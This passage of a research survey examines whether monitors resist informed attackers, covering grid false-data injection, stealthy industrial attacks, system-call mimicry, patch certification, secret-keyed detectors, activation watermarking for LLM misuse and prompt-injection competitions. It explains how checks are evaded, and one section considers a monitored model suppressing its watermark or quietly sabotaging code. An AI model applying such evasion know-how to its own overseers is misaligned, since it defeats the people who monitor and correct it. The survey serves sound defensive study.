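Whether an efficient program could ever perform the check is a separate question. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Fermat's test for whether $n$ is prime picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whatever the value of $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, which passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each 1 less than a prime factor of 561.

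A prime and a Carmichael number pass Fermat's test for different reasons, but the calculation doesn't show which reason applies. Better tests exist, but knowing Fermat's test doesn't show anyone how to find them, and mathematicians used it for a long time without them. Similarly, an AI system might predict what cameras will show without containing anything that distinguishes a safe diamond from one that only looks safe because a camera was tampered with.

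ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient program can tell apart, but was not very reassured by this because the claim that none exist is so broad. The post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim fails, ARC expects trouble for other approaches too, including attempts to understand a model's internal workings. One of its alternatives is to make tampering with the sensors harder than doing the task honestly.

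Even a working check might raise too many false alarms. If a thief arrives with a new kind of drill and the AI system stops the theft in a new way, the diamond is safe for a reason that is new to the monitor. Defining "the normal reason" more broadly would help, but could let real attacks through. For example, a model that always does whatever gains it power might behave well in training and badly later for the same underlying reason.

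One way to tell tampering from harmless novelty might be to ask what the cameras would show if the system carried out only part of its plan. Half-finished tampering could leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas half-finished protection would more often lead to a theft that all the cameras record. But if the thief is also tampering with the cameras, an honest system that defends only half of them would produce the same conflicting pictures.

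### Tests on language models

Experiments so far have used much simpler detectors than the one ARC has in mind. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions.

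On arithmetic, the best detector for each task ranked a Bob-like case as more suspicious than an Alice-like one in 98% to 100% of pairs. Results on other subjects were uneven. Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name when asked about city populations or the sentiment of a text, but the best detectors ranked only 58% of pairs correctly for populations and 74% for sentiment. No detector worked well across all the tasks and both models.

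Some earlier success came from an accident of the data, as with the blank borders of handwritten digits. The original test used the name Alice in every normal prompt, so a detector could do well by picking up the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names they had not learned from. Detection got worse or failed to improve in all but one of the tasks they compared.

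Nobody had trained these models to hide the difference from a detector, so the results are weak evidence about an adversary that tries to. They do suggest that adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't help much. Scores from different methods of reading the activations were strongly correlated across tasks and layers, at 0.97 and 0.99. Scores from detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were less correlated with these, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve detection.

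## Do checks hold when they rest on evidence the adversary cannot alter?

The checks that compared two answers about a recording or an image failed largely because the attacker could alter the material both answers were based on. A power grid's meters are spread over a large area, so an attacker who reaches some of them may not reach the rest. Engineers have been testing whether the meters' readings are consistent with each other since about 1970, so the grid is a good test of how much protected evidence helps.

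### Meters that must fit one physical state

Grid operators need to know the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) at each bus, a point where power lines meet. They estimate it from meters that measure the power entering or leaving each bus and flowing along each line. A common simplified model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ state variables and $e$ is the measurement error. The matrix $H$ describes how each state variable affects each reading, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are usually far more readings than state variables, so a faulty reading tends to clash with the others. A program finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the residual, $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

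This works well for broken meters. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows $H$ can pass the test exactly. The attacker chooses any error $c$ to put into the estimated state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The best-fitting state becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual doesn't change:

$$\|(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c)\| = \|z - H\hat{x}\|.$$

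Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the false readings fit together exactly as well as the true ones did. Engineers already had methods for groups of related bad readings, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all relied on bad readings producing large residuals.

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10, and the alarm threshold is 2. The best estimate is the average of the readings. The table shows what happens to some false readings.

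| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meter raised by 3 | 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 | yes |
| Two meters raised by 3 | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.45 | yes |
| All three raised by 3 | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| Two meters raised by 2.4 | 12.4, 12.4, 10 | 11.6 | 0.8, 0.8, −1.6 | 1.96 | no |

An attacker who controls all three meters can make the estimate as wrong as they like. If the operator secures one meter, no false change can leave the residual at zero, because the secured reading would have to move with the others. The attacker can still use the tolerance the operator allows for measurement error, as in the last row, but can shift the estimate by at most about 1.6.

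The difficulty of faking readings is therefore easiest to measure by the number of meters an attacker must alter. Liu and colleagues calculated this number for five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. An attacker who only wanted to cause an error anywhere in the grid needed to alter four meters in every grid, including the largest, which has 1,122 meters. The number is so small because most state variables affect only nearby readings. For example, the state variable for a bus at the end of a single line affects four readings: the power readings at that bus and its neighbour, and the readings at the two ends of the line.

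Attackers with more specific goals had to compromise more meters. To change one chosen variable without disturbing the others, an attacker needed to compromise at most ten meters in most cases, and fewer than 40 in the worst case on the 300-bus grid. Changing ten chosen variables on that grid required between 50 and 140 meters. The attacks took seconds to calculate.

An attacker who can't choose which meters to control can do much less. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of being able to cause some undetected error on the 300-bus grid, and about a 10% chance on the 118-bus grid. Even with a random 700 of the 1,122 meters, an attacker could change only 13 to 16 of the 299 state variables individually, without affecting the others.

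The operator has to secure at least $n$ meters to rule out these attacks, because Liu and colleagues proved that control of any $m - n + 1$ meters allows an exact attack. On the 300-bus grid, that means 299 meters, or about 27%. Securing $n$ meters is enough if their readings alone determine the whole state, because any false state would then change at least one secured reading. Later researchers have developed algorithms for finding the critical meters, for both attackers and defenders.

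These attacks are hard to carry out on a real grid. Power companies usually keep $H$ secret, and the attacker has to tamper with the meters or intercept their readings. The simulations also used the simplified linear model. But operators rely on the test to catch nearly all large errors, and it can't do that if an attacker who knows $H$ causes them.

### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

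The tolerance in the meter example let an attacker cause a small error without triggering an alarm. In a system that runs for hours, small errors can add up. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied how far an attacker could push a physical process this way.

One of their experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant. A controller keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. The monitor predicts the next sensor reading from a model of the process and compares it with the actual reading. One version of this test caught every attack they tried at first, including false sensor readings and a pump that ignored commands to stop.

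Those attackers did not try to match the model. An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can report readings just close enough to the prediction to avoid an alarm. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by definition, so it can't be used to compare monitors. Urbina and colleagues instead measure the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. They plot it against the average time between false alarms, since a defender can always reduce the damage by tolerating more false alarms.

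They prefer the time between false alarms to the false-positive rate because how often a given rate produces false alarms depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. If the monitor decides once a second, a rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Measuring the effort needed for faking starts from a fixed goal. This measure instead shows how much of the goal the attacker can reach without triggering an alarm, which suits goals that can be achieved to varying degrees, such as raising a water level.

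It also shows a large difference between two common kinds of test. A stateless test looks at each residual $r_k$ separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds $\tau$. A stateful test keeps a running total,

$$S_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ S_k + |r_k| - d\big),$$

and raises an alarm if the total exceeds $\tau$. The allowance $d$ keeps ordinary noise from building up.

Suppose a monitor checks the water level in a tank every second and each prediction starts from the last reported level. With a stateless threshold of 1 cm, an attacker can add 1 cm to the error every second, or 60 cm in a minute. With a stateful threshold of 1 cm and an allowance of 0.1 cm, the attacker can use up the 1 cm once and then add only 0.1 cm a second, for a total of 7 cm. (These numbers are invented, and in practice the two tests would need different thresholds to have the same number of false alarms.)

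To make the real tank overflow, an attacker had to make the sensor read at least 0.3 m too low. The stateful test could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, while the stateless test could do so only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test also did better on data from a large water utility and in simulations of a power grid, except at impractically low thresholds. Most of the earlier monitors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed were stateless.

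A better model of the process limits how fast and how far an attacker can push it undetected. With the most detailed model of the pH process, an attacker needed over five minutes to get the pH below 5, compared with under three minutes for simpler models. At the water utility, modelling two closely related signals together reduced the deviation an attacker could cause, provided the attacker controlled only one of them. The other signal then serves, like a secured meter, as evidence the attacker cannot alter.

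An attacker who controls a pump or valve but not the sensors has a harder task, because the sensors keep reporting what is happening. In a simulated grid, an attacker tampered with the equipment that keeps the frequency at 60 Hz, and the outcome depended on the controller as well as the monitor. With one common type of controller, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz without raising an alarm. Another type, which responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attacker could avoid an alarm only by gradually stopping the attack. Even a short deviation can be dangerous, however, because a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators.

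None of this helps if the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, because they can then put the plant in any condition while making the sensors report exactly what the model predicts.

### Protected records of what a program did

Software monitors often have a reliable record of a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or start another program. The operating system handles every call, so it can record which ones the program made. But an attacker who has taken over the program chooses the calls, and the monitor may record too little about them to detect the attack.

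Wagner and Soto tested a monitor that learns every run of six consecutive system calls that a program normally makes. They trained it on a file-transfer server for two days and confirmed that it detected a published attack. They then searched by computer for a version of the attack that, when padded with calls that had no useful effect, contained only runs the monitor had learned. The search found none because three of the calls the attack needed never appeared in the server's normal behaviour.

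The monitor had ruled out that attack, but not others that did similar harm. The original attack gave the intruder an interactive session on the machine. Wagner and Soto settled for secretly adding an administrator account, which needed only eight system calls. Their program hid those calls in a sequence of about 135 that would raise no alarm. Finding the sequence took a few hours. The attack became many times longer, but making extra system calls is almost no burden to an attacker.

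They tested only one monitor and one program, and did not run the finished attack on a live system, so the result doesn't establish how often such attacks would work. It still shows why an accurate record may not be enough. The monitor recorded the names of the calls but not their arguments, so opening an ordinary file looked the same as opening the password file. Later monitors also check the arguments, which leaves the attacker fewer harmless-looking calls to choose from.

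Control-flow integrity, the software check that inspired NIC's tests of neural networks, checks where a program jumps next. Programs often read the destination of a jump from memory, so an attacker who can overwrite that memory can redirect the program. The check compares each such destination with a fixed list of permitted ones and stops the program if the destination is not listed.

Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, examined the strictest possible list of allowed jumps, which permits a jump only if some normal run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this ideal list, so real ones are weaker. The researchers assumed an attacker who can rewrite the program's memory at one moment. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six widely used programs they studied. In the sixth, the web server Apache, the check stopped the flaw they studied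 from giving the attacker that ability.

The attacks work because a series of permitted jumps can still do something the programmer never intended. The list restricts where each jump may go, but not the order of jumps or the data the program uses. In the most extreme case, a program for accessing shared files already carries out any file command its user gives, so an attacker who controls its memory can supply the commands, and the check adds almost no protection.

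Adding a shadow stack made a larger difference. When one part of a program calls another, it stores the place to return to afterwards. A shadow stack keeps a second copy where the attacker can't write, and the program may return only to a place recorded there. An attacker with control of memory could run any code in all six programs before the shadow stack was added, but Carlini and colleagues could no longer do so in three of them afterwards.

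The web server nginx was one of the three. In normal operation, only its master process starts other programs, and with the shadow stack, no permitted path led from the process under attack to the code that does this. The attacker therefore could not start other programs but could still read files and memory. Protecting the record also slowed the program, and some designers had left out the shadow stack for that reason.

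Designers of control-flow checks had also been measuring success by the average reduction in permitted destinations. Like the detection rate in the water plant, this was a poor measure of what an informed attacker could still do. A 99% reduction in a program with 10 MB of code still leaves about 100,000 possible destinations, and an attack may need only a handful.

### Image checks that come with a proof

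An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can change the pixels under the sticker as much as they like but can't change the rest of the picture. If the defender knows the sticker's maximum size, an agreement check can take advantage of this. (Tramèr's theorem about detectors doesn't apply here, because patch size isn't a true distance.)

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, which makes several copies of the image and blanks out a different region in each. The regions overlap so that a patch of the permitted size lies entirely inside at least one of them, wherever it is placed. The monitor raises an alarm if the classifier labels any copy differently from the whole image.

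Suppose the classifier labels every blanked copy of the original image correctly, and an attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier mislabel the unblanked image. One blanked copy of the patched image has the entire patch blanked out, so it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original and still gets the correct label. That label differs from the one for the unblanked image, so the monitor raises an alarm. This happens even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the monitor.

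Like the secured meter, the copy without the patch gives the defender evidence the adversary cannot alter, and the defender doesn't need to know which copy it is.

The proof covers only certified images, meaning those whose blanked copies all get the right label. An object may be unrecognisable with part of it missing, so many images don't qualify. Zhou and colleagues say the best earlier methods failed to certify about one in four images from ImageNet.

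Their own method, HiCert, can also certify an image if the classifier mislabels some of its copies, as long as its confidence in those labels is low. The monitor raises an alarm for low confidence as well as for disagreement. If the copy without the patch has the same wrong label as the attacked image, its low confidence still triggers the alarm. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, HiCert reduced the gap between accuracy on normal images and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. However, the monitor also flags normal images that have a low-confidence copy.

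A related method, PatchCleanser, is designed to recover the right label instead of raising an alarm. If the blanked copies get different labels, it blanks out a second region in each and uses the new labels to choose the final one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports 83.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For 62.1% of photographs, no square patch covering 2% of the image could make PatchCleanser give a wrong answer.

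Even when the attacker can't alter the evidence, the guarantee can almost disappear if the classifier hasn't been trained on partly blanked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary traffic-sign classifiers and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Training the classifiers on blanked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The evaluation needed 666 runs of the classifier for each image.

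### Finding a hidden object

A patch can also make an object detector miss something, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. Researchers have done this with a printed T-shirt and with a patch well away from the object. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends against this attack with a second, cruder program that estimates where objects of any kind are. It raises an alarm if this program finds a cluster of evidence for an object where the main detector reports nothing.

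The second program is hard to fool because each of its features depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. In the main tests, the image was 416 pixels wide and the patch was 32 by 32, so the patch could affect at most 8 of the 48 feature positions along each side, or about 3% of all positions. The program also replaces any negative evidence for an object with zero, so an attacker can at most erase the evidence from the affected positions, not use them to cancel evidence from the others.

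Xiang and Mittal can therefore calculate the worst case. For each possible position of the patch, they set the affected evidence to zero and check whether enough remains to trigger an alarm. If enough remains for every position, the object is certified, meaning that no patch of that size can hide it without triggering an alarm. The context monitor that Yin and colleagues attacked had no such limit on how much evidence an attacker could alter.

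The second program misses many objects, so when only the main detector finds an object, DetectorGuard accepts its answer. This keeps false alarms down. With the common detector YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC photographs, the monitor wrongly raised an alarm on 4.0% of normal images, and a standard accuracy score fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%. The check roughly doubled the running time on one graphics processor but added almost no time when the two programs ran on separate ones.

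The certified rates are much less impressive. The table shows the share of objects that no patch could hide, with YOLOv4 as the main detector. KITTI is a set of photographs taken from cars.

| Images | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

These figures are lower bounds because an object doesn't count as certified if even one patch position might hide it, and a real attacker may not be able to use that position or find a pattern that works there. Small objects also lower the average, since over 15% of the objects in PASCAL VOC are smaller than the patch. For dogs, which tend to be larger in the photographs, the certified rate with a patch close by was about 60%.

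Still, the guarantee is weakest for a patch on the object itself, such as a printed T-shirt. It also covers only one patch of limited size. A power company can lock a meter, but a car manufacturer can't stop someone from using a larger sticker or adding a second one.

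## Does it help to keep part of the check secret or random?

Even if a defender can't stop an attacker from altering the evidence a monitor checks, a secret key may stop the attacker from predicting the result. The key is a number that determines the details of the check, so the attacker can know which invariant is checked without knowing exactly how.

Security engineers distrust secret designs because every copy of a product shares the same design, and replacing it after a leak means inventing a new one. Each installation can instead have its own short key, which the defender can change. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied Kerckhoffs's rule to software that looks for break-ins in network traffic, using a key to make each installation different enough from the others. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) does the same for image detectors and notes that the number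 of possible keys is exponential. A key made of 100 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{30}$ possible values, far too many to try.

Having many possible keys isn't enough if they all lead to nearly the same decisions. An attacker can then pick any key, evade that version of the monitor, and probably evade the real one too.

### A secret direction in a model's activations

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses a secret key to help companies that host language models detect misuse. These companies often use a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts and answers. Many guard models are free to download, so an attacker can test jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse) on a private copy until one passes.

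A probe has a similar weakness because it reads a direction that the model already uses to represent harmfulness, so an attacker who trains their own probe will find roughly the same direction. In activation watermarking, the defender instead picks a random direction $w$ as the key and trains the model to use it.

The company does this by fine-tuning the model, meaning that it trains the model a little further, on harmful and harmless answers. Let $h_t$ be the activations at the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word), and let $c_t$ be the cosine similarity between $h_t$ and $w$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The training minimises

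$$\sum_t \big(\mathrm{KL}_t - \lambda\, r_t\, c_t\big)\ \text{ for harmful answers}, \qquad \sum_t \big(\mathrm{KL}_t + \lambda\, r_t\, c_t\big)\ \text{ for harmless ones.}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and so keeps the model from changing more than it has to. The other term pushes the activations towards $w$ when the answer is harmful and away from it otherwise, with a strength set by the constant $\lambda$. The weight $r_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the harmful part of the answer, since later text tends to be more explicit.

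When the model is in use, the monitor averages $c_t$ over each answer, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. The company sets the threshold beforehand using harmless answers, to give a false-positive rate of 1% in the main tests.

Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.017 if $d$ is 3,600. Avoiding one direction therefore does almost nothing to avoid another.

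### How much the key helped

The attacker in these tests knows the original model, the training method and how the company draws keys. They have unlimited computing power and can send the hosted model as many prompts as they like. They don't know the key and never learn whether the monitor raised an alarm. They can best prepare by building their own copy with a different key and searching for prompts that work on it.

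The search program, AutoDAN, repeatedly mutates and recombines promising prompts. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate, first when AutoDAN searched without regard to the monitor and then when it also searched for prompts that would evade a substitute for the monitor.

| Monitor | Secret key | AutoDAN ignoring the monitor | AutoDAN adapted to a substitute |
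|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | no | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | no | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on activations | no | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | yes | 68% | 37% |

The probe is the most useful comparison because it had the same training data and read the same layers. Adapting the attack helped against the probe, as one would expect if the attacker's probe had found the same direction, but not against the watermark. The 37% is an average over pairs of keys, with individual pairs ranging from 24% to 59%.

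Aremu and colleagues conclude that their method more than halves the evasion rate of adaptive attacks. But an attacker who knows about the monitor can still use the ordinary attack, which evaded it 68% of the time. The adaptive attack's drop to 37% is also odd. If evading one key gave no information about evading another, prompts chosen to evade the first should still evade the second about 68% of the time. Keeping the key secret explains why adapting the attack didn't help, but not why it made the attack so much worse. The adapted search may have found weaker prompts.

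The figures for the guard models are also too low. The attacker used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as a substitute for both, but a real attacker could download the exact model and keep only prompts that pass it, which would bring evasion close to 100%. The key removes that near-certainty, but 68% is a safer estimate of the remaining evasion rate than 37%.

A stronger attacker might look for prompts that pass under many keys. Aremu and colleagues required prompts to evade four keyed copies, and only 16 of 1,000 did. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth, the same rate as with a single copy. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from 18% to 61%, so searching over more keys may still help. They believe some harmful answers produce only a weak signal whatever the key is, and an attacker who could find such answers reliably wouldn't need the key.

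In another test, the attacker built the copy from a different language model. AutoDAN's prompts got harmful answers from the unmonitored target 32% of the time, but only 0.5% of them got harmful answers and escaped the watermark. Translating requests into other languages succeeded less often without the monitor (24%) but succeeded undetected more often (13%).

The watermark takes little extra computation to run because the monitor uses activations the model already computes. Across seven standard tests of ability, the largest average loss was 2.2 percentage points, in programming. Changing the key requires fine-tuning the model again, which took about four hours on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. This is much faster than designing a new monitor.

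### Secret rounding of pixels

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses secret bits to detect altered images. The monitor scales each pixel value to a whole number, then rounds it down or up to a neighbouring prime, depending on that value's secret bit. A value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. A CIFAR-10 photograph needs 3,072 secret bits.

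The monitor then compares the image's surroundings in two spaces, the classifier's feature space and the space of rounded images. An altered image has moved away from images of its true class in the feature space, but it has hardly moved among the rounded images because the change to its pixels is small. The monitor measures this mismatch in six ways and gives the results to a small classifier, which decides whether to raise an alarm.

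On 12 of 13 attacks that ignored the monitor, this sorted normal and altered images with over 95% accuracy. The exception was blurring, at 86%. Kaul and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits $b$. Starting from an image $x_0$ with the label $y$, this attacker looks for an altered image $x$ that solves

$$\text{maximise}\quad \ell(f(x), y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_b\big[C(x, x_0; b)\big].$$

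The first term rises as the classifier $f$ moves away from the right label. The second term, averaged over random guesses of $b$, penalizes changes to the image's features, both the classifier's own and those of the rounded image. The detection rate was between 84% and 90% against two versions of this attack on three datasets of small images.

There are two reasons to doubt that the secret explains the result. First, neighbouring primes below 10,000 are never more than 36 apart. At a resolution of four decimal places, which Kaul and colleagues use as an example, switching keys therefore changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The rounded images would look almost identical under any key, and an attack that worked for one key would probably work for the rest. Second, both adaptive attacks assume that the attacker doesn't know the bits, so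 they don't measure how much knowing them would help.

The attack may also be too weak. Its first term pushes the classifier toward a different label, while its penalty keeps the classifier's features close to those of the original image. These goals conflict, because the classifier computes the label from those features. The monitor doesn't require the features to stay close to the original's, so an attack that copied the features of a normal image from a different class, as Sabour and colleagues did, might do better.

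The proofs in the paper's title guarantee a mismatch for an altered image only if the alteration leaves a wide enough gap between the image's nearer and farther neighbours in feature space. They don't answer the question, because an attacker can look for alterations that leave a smaller gap.

### When one solution works for every key

In an earlier image detector, different secrets led to similar checks. Shan, Wenger and colleagues, in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), trained classifiers to give a wrong label to any image containing a small planted pattern. Standard attacks tend to end up using this shortcut, so the images they produce cause activations like those the pattern causes. The monitor stores the pattern's average activations as a signature and raises an alarm if an image's activations are too close to it. It caught at least 94% of standard attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

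Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the defense's detection rate to 0% at a false-positive rate of 10%, after about two and a half hours' work. Keeping the signature secret didn't help, because standard attacks produce activations close to it. An attacker with access to the classifier can estimate the signature by running many of these attacks and averaging the activations.

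The designers then had the monitor compare only a random 5% of the units, which it could change at any time. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from about 90% to 40%. But Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked a version with random units on CIFAR-10 photographs and succeeded every time at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even with a threshold that flagged half of normal images, 92% to 93% of their attacks succeeded. An image that avoids matching the whole signature will usually avoid matching a random part of it too.

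We can put this in terms of the sets from the first section. Each key $k$ has its own set $I_k$ of cases that pass. An attacker who knows the key needs a member of $H \cap I_k$. One who doesn't, but wants to be certain of passing, needs a member of

$$H \cap \bigcap_k I_k,$$

the harmful cases that pass under every key. This set is smaller, so its cheapest member usually costs more, as with the fivefold distortion that dropout required. But random choice doesn't empty the set. If some harmful case passes under every key, no draw will catch it.

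An attacker may also settle for passing under most keys. If a harmful case passes under 37% of keys and the monitor draws a new key each time, it has a 5% chance of passing three times in a row. With a fixed key, a case that passes once will keep passing, and the attacker can also try different cases. If each has an independent 37% chance, the attacker needs fewer than three attempts on average to find one that passes, so the protection depends heavily on whether the first alarm stops them.

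Fresh randomness can reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) distinguishes it from a key that the defender uses in both training and operation. A shared key limits the loss of accuracy because the classifier can learn to work with the exact transformation it will meet later. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) used a shared key and reported that its transformation withstood attackers who guessed the key or used 30 different keys. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the key-based defence on which it builds. It combines secret keys with randomness by training with several keys and allowing a random choice among them during use.

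### What alarms give away

A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. An attacker can learn a monitor's secret key in the same way if they can make small changes to an input and see whether the alarm still goes off.

*KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) introduced a network monitor whose model of normal traffic and whose scores both depended on a secret key. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker could recover the key with a few test requests if they got feedback on them.

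A monitor whose secret leaks can be easier to evade than one with no secret. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) studied Anagram, a network monitor that used a secret mask to decide how to process each packet. An attacker who could send it chosen inputs for a short time could recover the mask, and could then evade the monitor more easily than the version without randomisation.

Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can query the monitor because they wanted to first test whether any monitor could withstand an adaptive attacker without that access. They make no claim about stronger attackers. Assuming that attackers lack this access is reasonable if the monitor works silently and the company reviews its alarms later. It is harder to defend if the company suspends an account soon after an alarm, since the suspension tells the attacker which prompt failed. If a monitor immediately blocks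 an AI agent's actions, the attacker learns the result of every attempt. Delaying the response would reveal less but would let the harmful action go ahead.

### When the model is the adversary

Activation watermarking assumes that the adversary is a user. The monitored model produces the signal only because it was trained to. Someone who trains the model further could weaken the signal without seeing the key, for example by rewarding harmful answers that raise no alarm. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned weights could compare the activations for harmful and harmless answers and try to estimate the direction, much as Carlini estimated the planted signature. The tests included neither attack.

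Fine-tuning has also built the direction into the model's weights, so the model isn't in the position of a user who has to guess the key. The argument that an attacker must work against a random, unknown direction therefore no longer applies. Nobody tested whether the model could find the direction or suppress it on purpose.

The signal also covers only the kinds of harm in the training examples. Aremu and colleagues used harmful and harmless answers to users' requests, and another AI model marked where the harmful part began. If none of those examples resembled sabotage, a model that quietly sabotaged its user's code might produce no signal, even if it made no attempt to evade the monitor.

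## How far do results on images carry over to monitors of AI agents?

Most of the evidence that informed attackers can fake an invariant comes from image classifiers. Some differences between AI agents and classifiers could make agent monitors harder to fool, while others could make them easier to fool.

### Searching through words instead of pixels

An image attacker can change a pixel very slightly and calculate how the change affects both the classifier and the monitor. An attacker who writes text can only swap one word for another, and as Nasr and colleagues point out, a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model. GCG, a common method, uses the model's gradients to guess which swaps might help and then tries them. It makes 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, to find a 20-token string.

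Simple programs soon found better attacks on images than any person could, but people were at first better than programs at attacking language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selected set of scenarios and defences. Their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants in their competition collectively succeeded every time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, in which contestants planted text in emails, files and web pages that agents would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

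In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI later trained a language model to write such attacks, rewarding it when an attack worked and training the target models to resist. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. Few attackers could build a similar system, because training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

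Weak search methods also make it harder for defenders to test their monitors. With images, testers can check an attack by allowing it unlimited distortion. If it still fails, the attack must be faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unrestricted attacks often fail without a lot of manual effort. So when a monitor stops an automated attack, the tester may not know whether the monitor was strong or the search was weak.

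The difficulty of searching through words protects a monitor only from attackers who can't train the model. Someone who trains the model can adjust its weights, which can change as gradually as pixel values. If they include a probe's score in the training loss, they can follow exact gradients, much as Carlini and Wagner did when they attacked image detectors.

### One attempt or many

An attacker can refine an image thousands of times before using it, but an agent may read a malicious email only once. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

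If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts at those mostly fail. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

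How vulnerable an agent is to attack also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

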